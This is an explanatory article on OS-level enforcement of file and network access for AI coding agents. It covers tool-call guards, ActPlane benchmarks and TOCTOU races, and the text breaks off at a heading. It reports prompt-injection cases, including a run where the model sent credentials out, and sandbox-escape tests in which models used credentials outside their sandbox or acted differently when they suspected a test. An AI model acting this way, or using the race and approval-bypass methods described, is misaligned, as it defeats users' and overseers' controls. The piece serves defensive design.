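# Enforcing file and network access for AI agents at the operating-system level

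## What happens when an agent's program opens a file or a connection?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and the commands often run on a programmer's own laptop, which also holds passwords, private keys and unrelated work. Enforcement at the operating-system level means that the operating system refuses any file or network operation outside the agent's permitted range, whichever program attempts it. The ideas behind this date from the 1970s, when people who shared large computers had to worry about programs that ran with a user's authority and did things the user didn't want.

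### One command, several processes

Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps the code for a web shop in `/home/ana/shop`. She asks a coding agent why the tests fail and makes that directory its workspace, where it is allowed to work. The agent runs a test script, which reads a configuration file and then connects to a package server (a machine that supplies software libraries) to download a missing library.

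A language model only produces text, so the program around it, called the agent harness, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle, starting from the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions and Ana's request, and sends the list to the model. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments, the harness parses it, executes it and appends the result to the list. The harness then sends the longer list back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the harness reaches its step limit. The paper mainly covers general-purpose personal agents such as OpenClaw,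 but coding agents use the same loop.

Here the tool call contains the line `./run-tests`. The harness passes it to a shell, a program that interprets command lines and starts other programs. The shell starts the script, which is the only program the model chose. The script then starts a test runner, and the test runner starts a package installer. Each running program is a process, and any process it starts is its child.

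All of these processes normally have Ana's permissions. On Linux, every process has numeric user and group IDs, and a child receives copies of its parent's, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, part of the system's reference manual. Loading a new program into the process usually doesn't change them. The exception is a program file marked set-user-ID, which runs with the file owner's identity. When a process tries to use a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, compares these IDs with the file's owner and group and picks the matching set of permissions to read, write or execute. This comparison identifies which user is acting, but doesn't take into account which program is running or for what purpose.

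So the package installer is allowed to read the private keys in Ana's home directory because Ana is. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, describes this as a large and often overlooked exposure, because coding agents run command-line tools with the user's permissions on machines that often hold a wide range of secrets.

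### Injected instructions and honest mistakes

One way this goes wrong is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets text into the material a model reads and the model acts on it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which NVIDIA ranks as the primary threat to coding agents, the attacker never talks to the agent. Instead, the attacker puts the text in a repository, a pull request, the project's version history, a file of instructions for agents, or the response of an outside tool server. The agent can therefore end up following the attacker's instructions even when Ana's request is innocent.

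The other source of harm is planning error, where the model misjudges what the task requires without any attacker involved. It might delete a directory it mistakes for old test output, or "repair" a settings file that three other projects share. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites rates of up to 17.1% for benign but out-of-scope actions under realistic prompting. That figure is the top of a range and counts unrequested actions, so it is not an accident rate. Still, it is high enough that a designer who plans only for attackers will leave a good deal of risk unaddressed.

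Rashidi separates what a model decides from what the operating system does with that decision, and argues that an attacker gains nothing from a successful injection if the execution layer refuses the action regardless of intent. That is true of the refused action, but the injected model can still take any action the rules permit. Even so, the separation is useful because the operating system doesn't have to determine who or what prompted a request. An attempt to open Ana's private key is the same request whether an attacker or the model's own muddled plan caused it.

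### From a name to an object

The test runner now has to read its configuration file. It cannot access the disk directly, because the kernel controls the disk, the network hardware and the division of memory between processes. A process uses these resources by making system calls, which are requests for the kernel to perform a particular operation. To open a file, it calls `open` with a path, such as `config/settings.toml`, and specifies whether the file should be opened for reading, writing or both.

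The kernel then walks the path to find what it leads to, following the steps in the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. The walk starts at the process's root directory if the path begins with a slash. Otherwise it starts at the process's current working directory, which a child process inherits from its parent and which here is `/home/ana/shop`. The kernel checks that the process may search this directory, looks up `config` in it, moves to the directory it finds and looks up `settings.toml` there. The special name `..` refers to the parent directory. At each step the kernel consults a directory entry, which pairs a name with an inode number.

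An inode is the filesystem's record of a file or directory, and it exists separately from the names that lead to it. Debian's *inode(7)* lists its typical contents as the owner and group, permissions, size, several timestamps, file type and a count of hard links. Inode numbers are unique only within one filesystem, so software must use both the inode number and the filesystem's device to identify a file reliably.

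A hard link is an additional directory entry for the same inode. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* describes it as indistinguishable from the original file. A symbolic link is a small file whose content is another path. When the kernel reaches one partway through resolving a path, it resolves the link's path and continues from where that leads. Linux follows at most 40 links in a single resolution. Unlike hard links, symbolic links can refer to directories and cross from one filesystem to another. They can also hold a path at which nothing exists.

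Suppose Ana once made a hard link so that the shop's settings and a file in her private directory would always match. The workspace also contains a symbolic link.

| Name | What the directory entry leads to | What `open` normally reaches |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.toml` | inode 5012, a regular file | inode 5012 |
| `/home/ana/private/deploy.toml` | inode 5012, the same regular file | inode 5012 |
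| `/home/ana/shop/latest.toml` | inode 5020, a symbolic link containing `config/settings.toml` | inode 5012 |

A rule that permits everything under `shop` and forbids everything under `private` allows or blocks access to inode 5012 depending on which name a program uses. Ana may have meant the rule to protect the contents of her private files, but it restricts only the names that programs can use to open them.

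Where a path leads also depends on mounts. Mounting a filesystem attaches it at a directory, and the directory's path then leads to the root of the new filesystem instead of to what was there before. A Linux process can also have a private set of mounts, called its mount namespace, so the same path can lead two processes to different files at the same time.

When the walk ends and the permission checks succeed, `open` returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses to refer to the open file. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* specifies that the descriptor still refers to the object the kernel originally opened, even if somebody later deletes the name or points it at another file. By default, a descriptor also stays open when the process loads a new program, so a child can use an inherited descriptor to read a file that it never opened by name.

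Opening a network connection works similarly. The installer looks up a server name, such as `packages.example`, in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, to get a numeric address. It obtains a socket, a communication endpoint that, like an open file, the process holds through a file descriptor. It then calls `connect` with the numeric address and a port number, which selects a service on the remote machine. The call doesn't include the server's name. Many names can share one address, and one name can move between addresses, so a rule about server names has much the same problem as a rule about file names.

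### What a trustworthy check requires

The usual standard comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out and did not protect against malicious users who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs. An agent that has taken in an attacker's instructions is much like such a user.

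Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks each reference by a subject (a user or a program) to an object (a file, a device or another program) against a list of what that subject may do. The report sets three requirements for the mechanism that carries this out:

1. It must be tamper proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs may go around it, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
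3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise there is no way to establish that it works correctly in every case.

These requirements are harder to satisfy than they look. Anderson applied them to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system did essential work on the program's behalf with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which made it much too large to verify.

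The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, though no single machine runs all of them. Checks inside the kernel can come fairly close to meeting the first two requirements, but they fall well short of the third. A flaw in an unrelated part of the kernel can undo a correct check.

A related design principle, complete mediation, dates from 1975. It requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, designers should also be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An ordinary file descriptor relies on such a remembered result. The kernel checks the permission bits at `open` and does not check them again at each later read. If Ana withdraws permission while the test runner has the file open, the test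 runner can keep reading it.

### Three places for the check

A check on Ana's agent can run in the harness, at the system call, or inside the kernel at the point where the kernel accesses the file or connection.

A check in the harness is a tool-call guard, which reads a proposed command or path before it runs. It has more context than any other check, including Ana's request and her whole conversation with the model. But the command it receives here is `./run-tests`, which mentions neither the configuration file nor the package server. NVIDIA points out that once control passes to a child process, the application can neither see nor control what the child does, so the guard fails Anderson's second requirement. It may also fail the first, because the harness ordinarily runs under Ana's account, like the programs it has to restrain. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined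 enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed their input.

Pirch and colleagues also compare the harness to a kernel and the model to an untrusted user. The analogy is a good source of design ideas, but it fails once the harness has started a program. The program still has to go through the operating system's kernel for every file it opens, but it needs nothing more from the harness.

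Every process in the agent's family tree must make a system call to open a file or a connection, so a check at this point covers both the test runner's `open` and the installer's `connect`. Linux's seccomp facility filters calls here. However, the kernel has not yet resolved the path passed to `open`. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002), which presents a general framework for access control in Linux, rejects system-call interception as a general basis, even though it requires no modification to the kernel. The section on *LSM Design* explains that checks there are not free of races, may duplicate code and may lack the context that a decision needs. In Ana's case, a checker that has to know which inode `config/settings.toml` leads to must resolve the path itself. That repeats the kernel's work, and a link along the path could change before the kernel resolves it.

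Wright and colleagues put their checkpoints deeper in the kernel. The kernel reaches them after it has resolved the path and holds the inode, so a security module can refuse the operation on that object. The checkpoints also cover other objects, which include running tasks and open files, according to a companion paper, *Linux Security Module Framework*. The paper also explains why the kernel gained a framework instead of a single official policy. Many security projects were competing, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, preferred to let each supply its own model as a loadable module. Modules that use these checkpoints today include Landlock, which lets a process restrict itself and its future children.

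In the table above, the kernel has already resolved all three names to inode 5012 when the check runs, so a module whose rules attach to inodes can give the same answer for all of them. For the installer's connection, the module receives the socket and a copy of the numeric address that the installer can no longer change. The kernel doesn't hold Ana's request, so a module can determine which process is opening which file, but not whether that was a sensible way to investigate a failing test. The information needed for that judgment stays in the harness.

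## Why is it not enough to check an agent's commands before they run?

A tool-call guard checks the text of a request, which is either a command line or, for a file edit, a path and the new contents. It can compare this text with a list of forbidden patterns, send it to a second language model to assess, or show it to Ana. The guard has no further role once the program starts.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what checking commands before they run can miss: child processes, shell commands issued from inside another program, compiled programs, and scripts that the agent wrote earlier. Scripts are hard to check because the agent writes and runs them in separate tool calls. The first call is a permitted edit to a workspace file, and the second may contain only the file's name.

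### A commit inside a build script

Ana keeps the shop's history in Git, which records each version of a project as a commit. Her instructions tell the agent to "Run the tests before committing", and a guard in the harness enforces this. Whenever a command contains `git commit`, the guard searches the session's earlier tool calls for a successful `./run-tests` since the latest edit, and blocks the commit if it finds none.

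The agent edits the code that calculates shipping costs and then runs `./build.sh`, an ordinary build script that a colleague of Ana's wrote last year. The script's final lines raise the version number and commit everything that has changed. The guard receives only the text `./build.sh`, finds no `git commit` in it and allows the command. The project's history now contains an untested change to the shipping code, even though nobody was attacking the system.

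The guard could also search `build.sh`, which would catch this commit, but the script could call a second script or a compiled program, which is not readable text, or assemble its commands from a settings file while running. The guard would then have to predict a program's behaviour from its contents, and no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever run a given command. According to Rashidi, most of the deployed denylists (lists of forbidden commands) that researchers have tested were fragile even for commands that do appear in the request.

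The guard can also refuse a commit it should allow. If `build.sh` had run the tests itself and they had passed, the guard would have no record of that and would refuse the next commit the agent requested directly.

A check in the kernel doesn't have to predict what a command will do, because `git` must start as a process before it can commit anything, and starting a program takes a system call. ActPlane, an enforcement system built by Zheng and colleagues, checks at that point. One of its rules, taken from a real Go project, terminates `git commit` in any of the agent's processes unless `go test` has finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, since the last write to a Go source file. The rule still applies if the edit, the tests and the commit each happen inside a script. But it depends on recognising the command `git`, so it would not match a different program that wrote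 commits itself, although that program's file writes and connections would still go through the kernel.

### Five guards on the same 190 traces

To measure the difference, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 607 rules that an operating system could enforce. They sampled 38 of these rules from 15 projects. Twenty concern a single event, such as deleting a file from a protected directory, and the other 18 depend on several events, like the rule about tests.

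For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, which are simulated work sessions with user prompts, file operations, shell commands and test runs. The agent was given the rule and the project's code but no information about the guards. Two of the five traces comply with the rule, though they come close to the boundary or resemble a violation. The other three break it. In a direct trace, the agent performs the forbidden operation in a tool call. In a script trace, it writes a script in one step and runs it in another, so the operation happens in a child process. In a hidden trace, it puts the operation in an auxiliary file behind an entry point that looks harmless. In total, there are 190 traces, of which 76 comply and 114 do not.

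The researchers replayed every trace under five systems and let the agent under test take up to five more steps, to see whether it started following the rules again after the system intervened. Three of the systems check tool calls. One is a language model that allows or blocks each call. Another matches fixed patterns of text, as the hooks in commercial coding agents do. The third, FIDES, attaches labels to data as it passes between tools and checks the labels at each call. The other two systems are the full ActPlane and a version of it that doesn't tell the agent which rule it broke or how to comply.

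A violation counts as correctly handled if the system caught it and the agent then complied. A compliant trace counts as correct if it finished without a wrongful intervention.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
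| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A guard that did nothing would score 40%, because it would leave all 76 compliant traces alone. The three tool-level guards scored only five to nine points higher. They detected 34% to 40% of the violations, compared with 77.2% for ActPlane, and wrongly interrupted about a third of the compliant sessions. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but worse on the script and hidden traces, scoring close to zero on the hidden ones.

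The researchers designed the test so that two out of every three violations take an indirect route. Agents may take such routes more or less often in ordinary work, so Ana can't use the overall scores to estimate how much each guard would miss in a normal week. The same researchers also built ActPlane, and they used a language model to do the scoring. But they checked by hand the judgments that the scoring model had flagged for review, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. They also repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%.

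ActPlane's errors came largely from the wording of its rules. A language model had translated each project's instructions into rules, and some were too narrow to catch the violation. Others were so broad that they matched permitted actions, causing 17 of the 18 wrongful interruptions of compliant sessions. When the researchers gave the model evidence from the missed violations and let it revise each rule once, detection rose to 94.7%. They measured this on the same traces, so the result shows that the rules can be repaired but is weak evidence of how well the revised rules would work on new cases.

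### Detection without an explanation

The version without explanations ran the same kernel engine as the full system and detected almost as many violations, 86 (75.4%) against 88 (77.2%), but it corrected fewer than the text patterns did. The agent complied after 27 of the 86 detections without explanations, and after 86 of the 88 with them.

On Linux, a program that tries something forbidden usually gets an error code such as EPERM ("operation not permitted"). The same code can result from a security rule or from an ordinary mistake in a file's permissions. It gives an agent little information about what went wrong, and a capable agent may well look for another way to finish the job. The Go project's rule has a message attached, "Run `go test ./...` before committing", which identifies the step the agent skipped.

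So detection alone doesn't make an agent comply, though the size of the effect should be interpreted with care. In ActPlane's full set of 607 rules, two thirds of the clauses block nothing and only notify the agent, and a notification without its message has no effect. If the 38 sampled rules have a similar mix, then in some of the 59 failures nothing blocked the agent. That would also help explain why the version without explanations disturbed only one compliant session while the full system disturbed 18.

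The score also measures compliance rather than harm. When a rule blocks an operation before it runs, that operation fails whatever the agent does next. A silent refusal is therefore enough to protect Ana's private key on that attempt, but if she wants the tests run, it leaves the agent stuck or trying something else.

### Asking the user

Many harnesses pass the decision to a person. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could read files freely at launch but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts.

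That number doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes is presumably harmless. But Anthropic also found that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic later ran commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, and this cut prompts by 84%.

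Even a tireless reviewer would have the same problem as the guard, because the prompt on Ana's screen would show only `./build.sh`, and she would have to remember what her colleague put at the end of the script.

Approval also can't stop code that runs before the user is asked. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the harness read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the project, and those settings could start a program. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

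Claude Code's newer auto mode replaces many of these prompts with an automated check. By Anthropic's figures, the check catches about 83% of overeager actions before they execute and misses roughly one in six. That miss rate is tolerable for unwanted edits to a help page but far too high for the private keys in Ana's home directory.

### When the instruction comes from the user

In the build-script example, the guard lacked information about what the script would do. Even when a guard can inspect the relevant command, it may still let it through, as happened in an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, containing a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but they included reading the file that held the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and sending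 its contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of those runs.

Anthropic's model-level safeguards assess an action largely by what the user intended. Here the user had typed the instruction, so the safeguards had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. This is a problem for tool-call guards because their main advantage over the kernel is access to the user's request, and here the attacker had written that request.

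Twenty-five runs of a single prompt aren't enough to show how often attacks like this succeed in general. Some other attacks succeed far less often. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. But the email in the exercise needed to fool only one employee, and after that the model offered almost no resistance.

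According to Anthropic, only restrictions on the agent's environment work in this situation. A filesystem rule can stop the agent from accessing the credentials file, and a control on egress (traffic leaving the sandbox for the network) can block the upload. Both work even if the email persuades the employee.

### A model's restraint

Another hope is that better models will stay within their limits, and recent ones do so much more often. The clearest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 and offers to approved organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical work (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios,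 compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the model gets a routine task and something useful for that task lies outside the sandbox. An agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports, so the experiment endangers nobody. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* says the models ran without the commercial products' safeguards. The newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos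 5. This measure is narrower than the one behind the 3.1% and 39% above, because it counts only uses that any reasonable reading of the task would forbid.

Instructions helped here, much as explanations did in the ActPlane experiment. The researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' standing instructions, including one to stop and report when a task required access the model didn't have. According to Clubic, the models then went outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The recent models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter.

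Nobody yet knows how far the low numbers would carry over to real work. The four recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of the Siren scenarios, and the researchers can't tell whether the models' caution comes from that suspicion or from training. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes the related complaint that the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In 43% of the transcripts from a separate audit, investigators found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice.

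Even if the improvement is genuine, it applies to particular models in particular situations, and the figure fell from 39% to 3.1% between versions of the same product line. Ana's harness may use a different model next month, perhaps a cheaper one from another company, and the rule that protects her private key has to work equally well with that model.

### What the harness does better

The kernel has no information about the agent's task. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules of conduct in the instruction files of the 64 projects they studied, and 17% of these concern only reasoning, communication or style. No operating system can check a rule such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes". Another 38% are about what files contain, such as a preferred way of writing code, which is a job for tools that analyse source code.

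Many of the remaining rules need interpretation before anything can enforce them. Of all the rules that involve files, commands or connections in some way, 73.6% depend on context beyond their own wording. "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until somebody works out which command runs that project's full test suite. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on whether Ana has approved the update, and any approval would be in the conversation that the harness keeps. A tool-call guard can check that conversation and prompt her if the answer isn't there.

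The harness can also tell the model why a command was refused. The model receives the reason in the next message and can change its plan, which a bare error code rarely allows. ActPlane itself relies on the harness to deliver these explanations. Its kernel engine reports only which rule matched, software outside the kernel turns the match into a sentence, and hooks in the harness pass that sentence to the model.

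## How can a file change between the check and the use?

An agent using a file tool names the file it wants, so a guard can look up where the path leads before the tool opens the file. This makes file tools look easier to guard than scripts, but after the lookup, another process can change where the path leads before the tool acts.

A program has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race when it checks something and later relies on the result, even though the thing it checked could have changed in between. Linux and macOS belong to the Unix family, and *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) points out that Unix doesn't guarantee that the filesystem stays the same from one system call to the next. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) defines the race window as the time from the end of the check to when the kernel resolves the path for the actual use.

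### The same path, resolved twice

A typical workspace guard, such as the one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), resolves each path and rejects any that leads outside the project, including through symbolic links. Suppose Ana's harness has such a guard and runs shell commands in a sandbox that blocks access to `/home/ana/private`, but its own file tool has all of Ana's permissions. The workspace contains `release/keys.toml`, a template with dummy keys. Ana's real keys are in `/home/ana/private/keys.toml`.

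1. The agent asks the file tool to read `release/keys.toml`.
2. The guard resolves the path, finds an ordinary file in the workspace and allows the read.
3. A process that an earlier command left running replaces the `release` directory with a symbolic link to `/home/ana/private`.
4. The file tool calls `open` with the path the guard allowed. The kernel resolves it again, follows the link and opens the real keys.
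5. The harness sends the contents to the model.

The guard's check was correct when it ran. The sandbox prevents the leftover process from opening the real keys itself, but the process could still rearrange the workspace to change what a more privileged program would open. If commands ran with all of Ana's permissions, the process could read the keys directly, without needing a race. The danger is therefore greatest in harnesses that confine commands but not their own tools. The change can also happen without hostile intent. For example, switching Git branches can replace a directory with a link while a tool is working.

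One common fix is to clean the path string by removing `..` and rejecting paths that begin with a slash. This does not help here, because `release/keys.toml` contains neither. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* on the Go programming language blog, considers such cleaning sufficient only when attackers have no access to the local filesystem. A coding agent can hardly meet that condition, since much of its job is creating and renaming files.

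Resolving the path once and passing on the result is better, but it leaves the same gap between the check and the use. In Neil's example, a program follows every link, confirms that the resulting path stays inside the allowed directory, and then opens that path. The path contains no links when the program computes it. But it is only a string, so `open` has to look up each directory in it again, and by then any of them may have been replaced with a link.

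Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, found this mistake in his own prototype, built to prevent it. The prototype, a macOS system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells, lets the agent reach files only through a broker, a separate program that checks each request. An early version of the broker opened the resolved path and refused a link in its last component, but not in the directories before it. Commey added two defences. The broker now opens the directories one at a time and works from their descriptors, and the programs it starts can't create further processes, which could otherwise keep running and change a directory later. A directory swap succeeded in 10 of 10 trials with both defences removed, and in none with either one in place.

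Ten trials of one kind of swap is a small test, and the ban on new processes also blocks legitimate work. Ana's test script could not start its test runner under such a rule. The prototype failed three of seven complete workflows, including a build that needed a subprocess.

### Files that do not exist yet

When the agent tries to create a file, the guard has no inode to check. It can resolve the directories that already exist, but the rest of the path is only text. Commey's broker appends the missing components exactly as written in the request and rejects any `..` among them.

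Capitalization in file names also caused a problem. The default macOS filesystem ignores case when looking up files. Resolving the path of an existing file returns its stored spelling, but a new file keeps the spelling in the request. A write to a new file at `.VSCODE/tasks.json` therefore matched none of the broker's rules, although a code editor would later open the file as `.vscode/tasks.json` and could run the tasks in it. Commey fixed this by ignoring case when matching rules.

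Another process can also take a new file's name before the program creates the file. *RaceGuard*, by Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, describes a program that picks an unused name for a new file. Before the program creates it, another process creates a link with that name, and the program overwrites the file the link points to. If the link points to a path where nothing exists, the program creates a file there. This matters because some files change how a system behaves just by existing.

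A Unix program can tell `open` to create a file only if the name is free, and the kernel then checks the name and creates the file in one step. This protects only the last component of the path, and the directories before it can still change. RaceGuard, as Dean and Hu summarise it, changes the kernel to record which names a process looked up and found missing. If the process then tries to open one of those names and a file is now there, the call fails.

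### Minutes, microseconds or a whole session

The gap between the check and the use tends to be long when a person has to approve the action. Ana might answer a prompt in a few seconds, or she might not see it until after lunch.

The OpenClaw agent had several flaws of this kind in early 2026. Before version 2026.2.25, it validated a command's working directory at approval but resolved it at execution, so a link could lead somewhere else by then, according to *CVE-2026-32043* (2026) in the OSV vulnerability database. In version 2026.2.25, a link higher up the directory's path could still change after approval, and the approved command could then run in a different place, as GCVE's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) records. The developers fixed this by preparing a plan at approval time that cannot be altered afterwards. Before version 2026.3.8, an attacker could also get a script approved and then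 edit it before it ran, according to GitLab (2026). In each case, the text the user approved stayed the same, so the user would have seen nothing wrong in it.

Commey found two similar faults in his broker. In the first, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link called `cert.txt`. A script then pointed the link at a file of passwords, and the approval still matched. In the second, the reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo, and the agent added a malicious file to it before presenting the approval. The broker now ties each approval to the object the path resolves to or, for a commit, to its staged contents, and recomputes these at execution. Each approval also works only once and expires after ten minutes. The expiry alone would be weak protection, since ten minutes is plenty of time to change a link.

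As with Ana's build script, an approved command can have an unexpected effect even if nothing changes after the approval. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code in a repository with a hook, a script that Git runs automatically. The hook added every changed file to each commit. The harness had approval for one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, but in 9 of 20 runs the commit included an edit that the approval was not meant to cover. Wang then tried a token that records the approved tool, arguments and session. The command still matched the approval, so the token changed the outcome in only one of the 20 runs.

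The gap between a guard's lookup and a tool's `open` is often well under a millisecond. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) timed a permission check followed by an `open` at 3 microseconds (millionths of a second) on a Linux machine of the time, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply to Dean and Hu's paper of the same title. OpenClaw had this gap in a function for writing files inside an allowed directory. If a link changed after the function resolved the path but before it wrote, the function could create or empty a file outside the directory, according to GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026).

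A similar gap opens between deciding on a sandbox's policy and applying it. For example, the program runc sets up containers, which are groups of processes with their own view of the filesystem. An older version checked that a directory lay inside the container's files before asking the kernel to mount a filesystem there. The request gave the directory's path, which the kernel resolved again, so an attacker could change where the path led after the check. Naeem and Henry measured a median window of at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs.

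A policy can also stay out of date for a whole session. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's sandbox did not protect the settings file `.claude/settings.json` if the file was missing at start-up, according to *CVE-2026-25725* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would later run with the host's privileges. The code did not have to act in a brief gap between check and use, because the file stayed unprotected for the rest of the session.

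Short windows also make testing unreliable, because a vulnerable program can look repaired if the test doesn't make its change within the window. Naeem and Henry built a tool called Chronos that pauses a program just before the kernel handles the critical call, makes the change and then lets the call continue. Using Chronos, the attack on the old version of runc succeeded in all 100 runs. Two simpler checkers, which looked only at the final effect, wrongly reported the vulnerable version as fixed in 800 trials where the change had not taken effect in time. Chronos produced no such errors. It also helped uncover incomplete repairs in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and rpm, which installs software. Both programs still resolved some paths by name after the repairs. Passing an ordinary race test a thousand times is therefore weak evidence that a guard is safe.

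### Making an attacker win many races

Forcing an attacker to win many races might make a program safe if each race is hard to win. Dean and Hu proposed this for set-user-ID programs, which often run with an administrator's permissions on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program can call `access` to check whether the user may read a file and then call `open`, which is the same structure as Ana's guard and file tool.

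Dean and Hu first proved that no sequence of these calls is completely safe under three assumptions: the program can check the user's permission only through the path, no call both checks this permission and returns a fixed handle on the file, and the attacker can win every race. In their proof, the attacker puts a permitted file at the path before each check and replaces it with a forbidden one afterwards. Every check reaches the permitted file and every other call reaches the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

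They then replaced the assumption that the attacker always wins with a probability *p* of winning each race. Their program checks and opens the file, repeats this pair of calls *k* more times, and confirms each time that it has opened the same file. This makes 2*k* + 2 calls with 2*k* + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker needs a well-timed change in every gap. If the races are independent, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about

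p^(2k+1)

For *k* = 7, the attacker must win 15 races. The highest success rate measured for a single race under realistic conditions was slightly above 0.1, with 117,573 successes in a million attempts on a two-processor machine. On a single-processor Linux machine, there was one success in 1.5 million attempts. If *p* is 0.1, the probability of winning all 15 races is one in a million billion. Since a million attempts took tens of hours, this looked like ample protection.

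Dean and Hu admitted that the assumption of independent, identical races was "obviously not realistic", and recommended random delays to stop an attacker from synchronising with the program. They tested the idea on races they had deliberately made easy for the attacker to win. Their own attack program, which had to guess at the random delays, succeeded almost every time without repetition, in 43% of attempts with one extra round and in 0.55% with five.

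Borisov and colleagues replied with a better attack and tested it against a version of the defence that included random delays. The table compares the attack's results with the formula's prediction for *p* = 0.1.

| Extra rounds (*k*) | Races to win | Predicted success rate | Linux | Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| 100 | 201 | 10⁻²⁰¹ | 22 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

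The formula is correct for independent races with a small *p*, but neither condition held. An attacker who controls the files that a program looks up can slow the lookup and detect when it has begun. Both abilities help in every gap, so someone who can win one race can usually win the next. Borisov and colleagues also defeated a variant in which the program made its calls in a random order.

They recommended a different approach, which Dean and Hu had also mentioned. The program starts a child process that has only the user's permissions, and the child opens the file and passes the descriptor back. This way, the kernel checks the user's permissions as part of opening the file. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for seven extra rounds and 393 for a hundred.

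In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) proposed a stronger repair that also needs no change to the kernel. One of them, David Wagner, had helped to break Dean and Hu's version. The journal version, *Portably solving file races with hardness amplification* (2008), presents the method as immune even to an attacker who always knows what the program is doing and can synchronise with it perfectly. Borisov's result therefore doesn't rule out every probabilistic repair, but a designer can't calculate a safety margin by raising the success rate of one clumsy attack to a high power.

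### Races between tool calls

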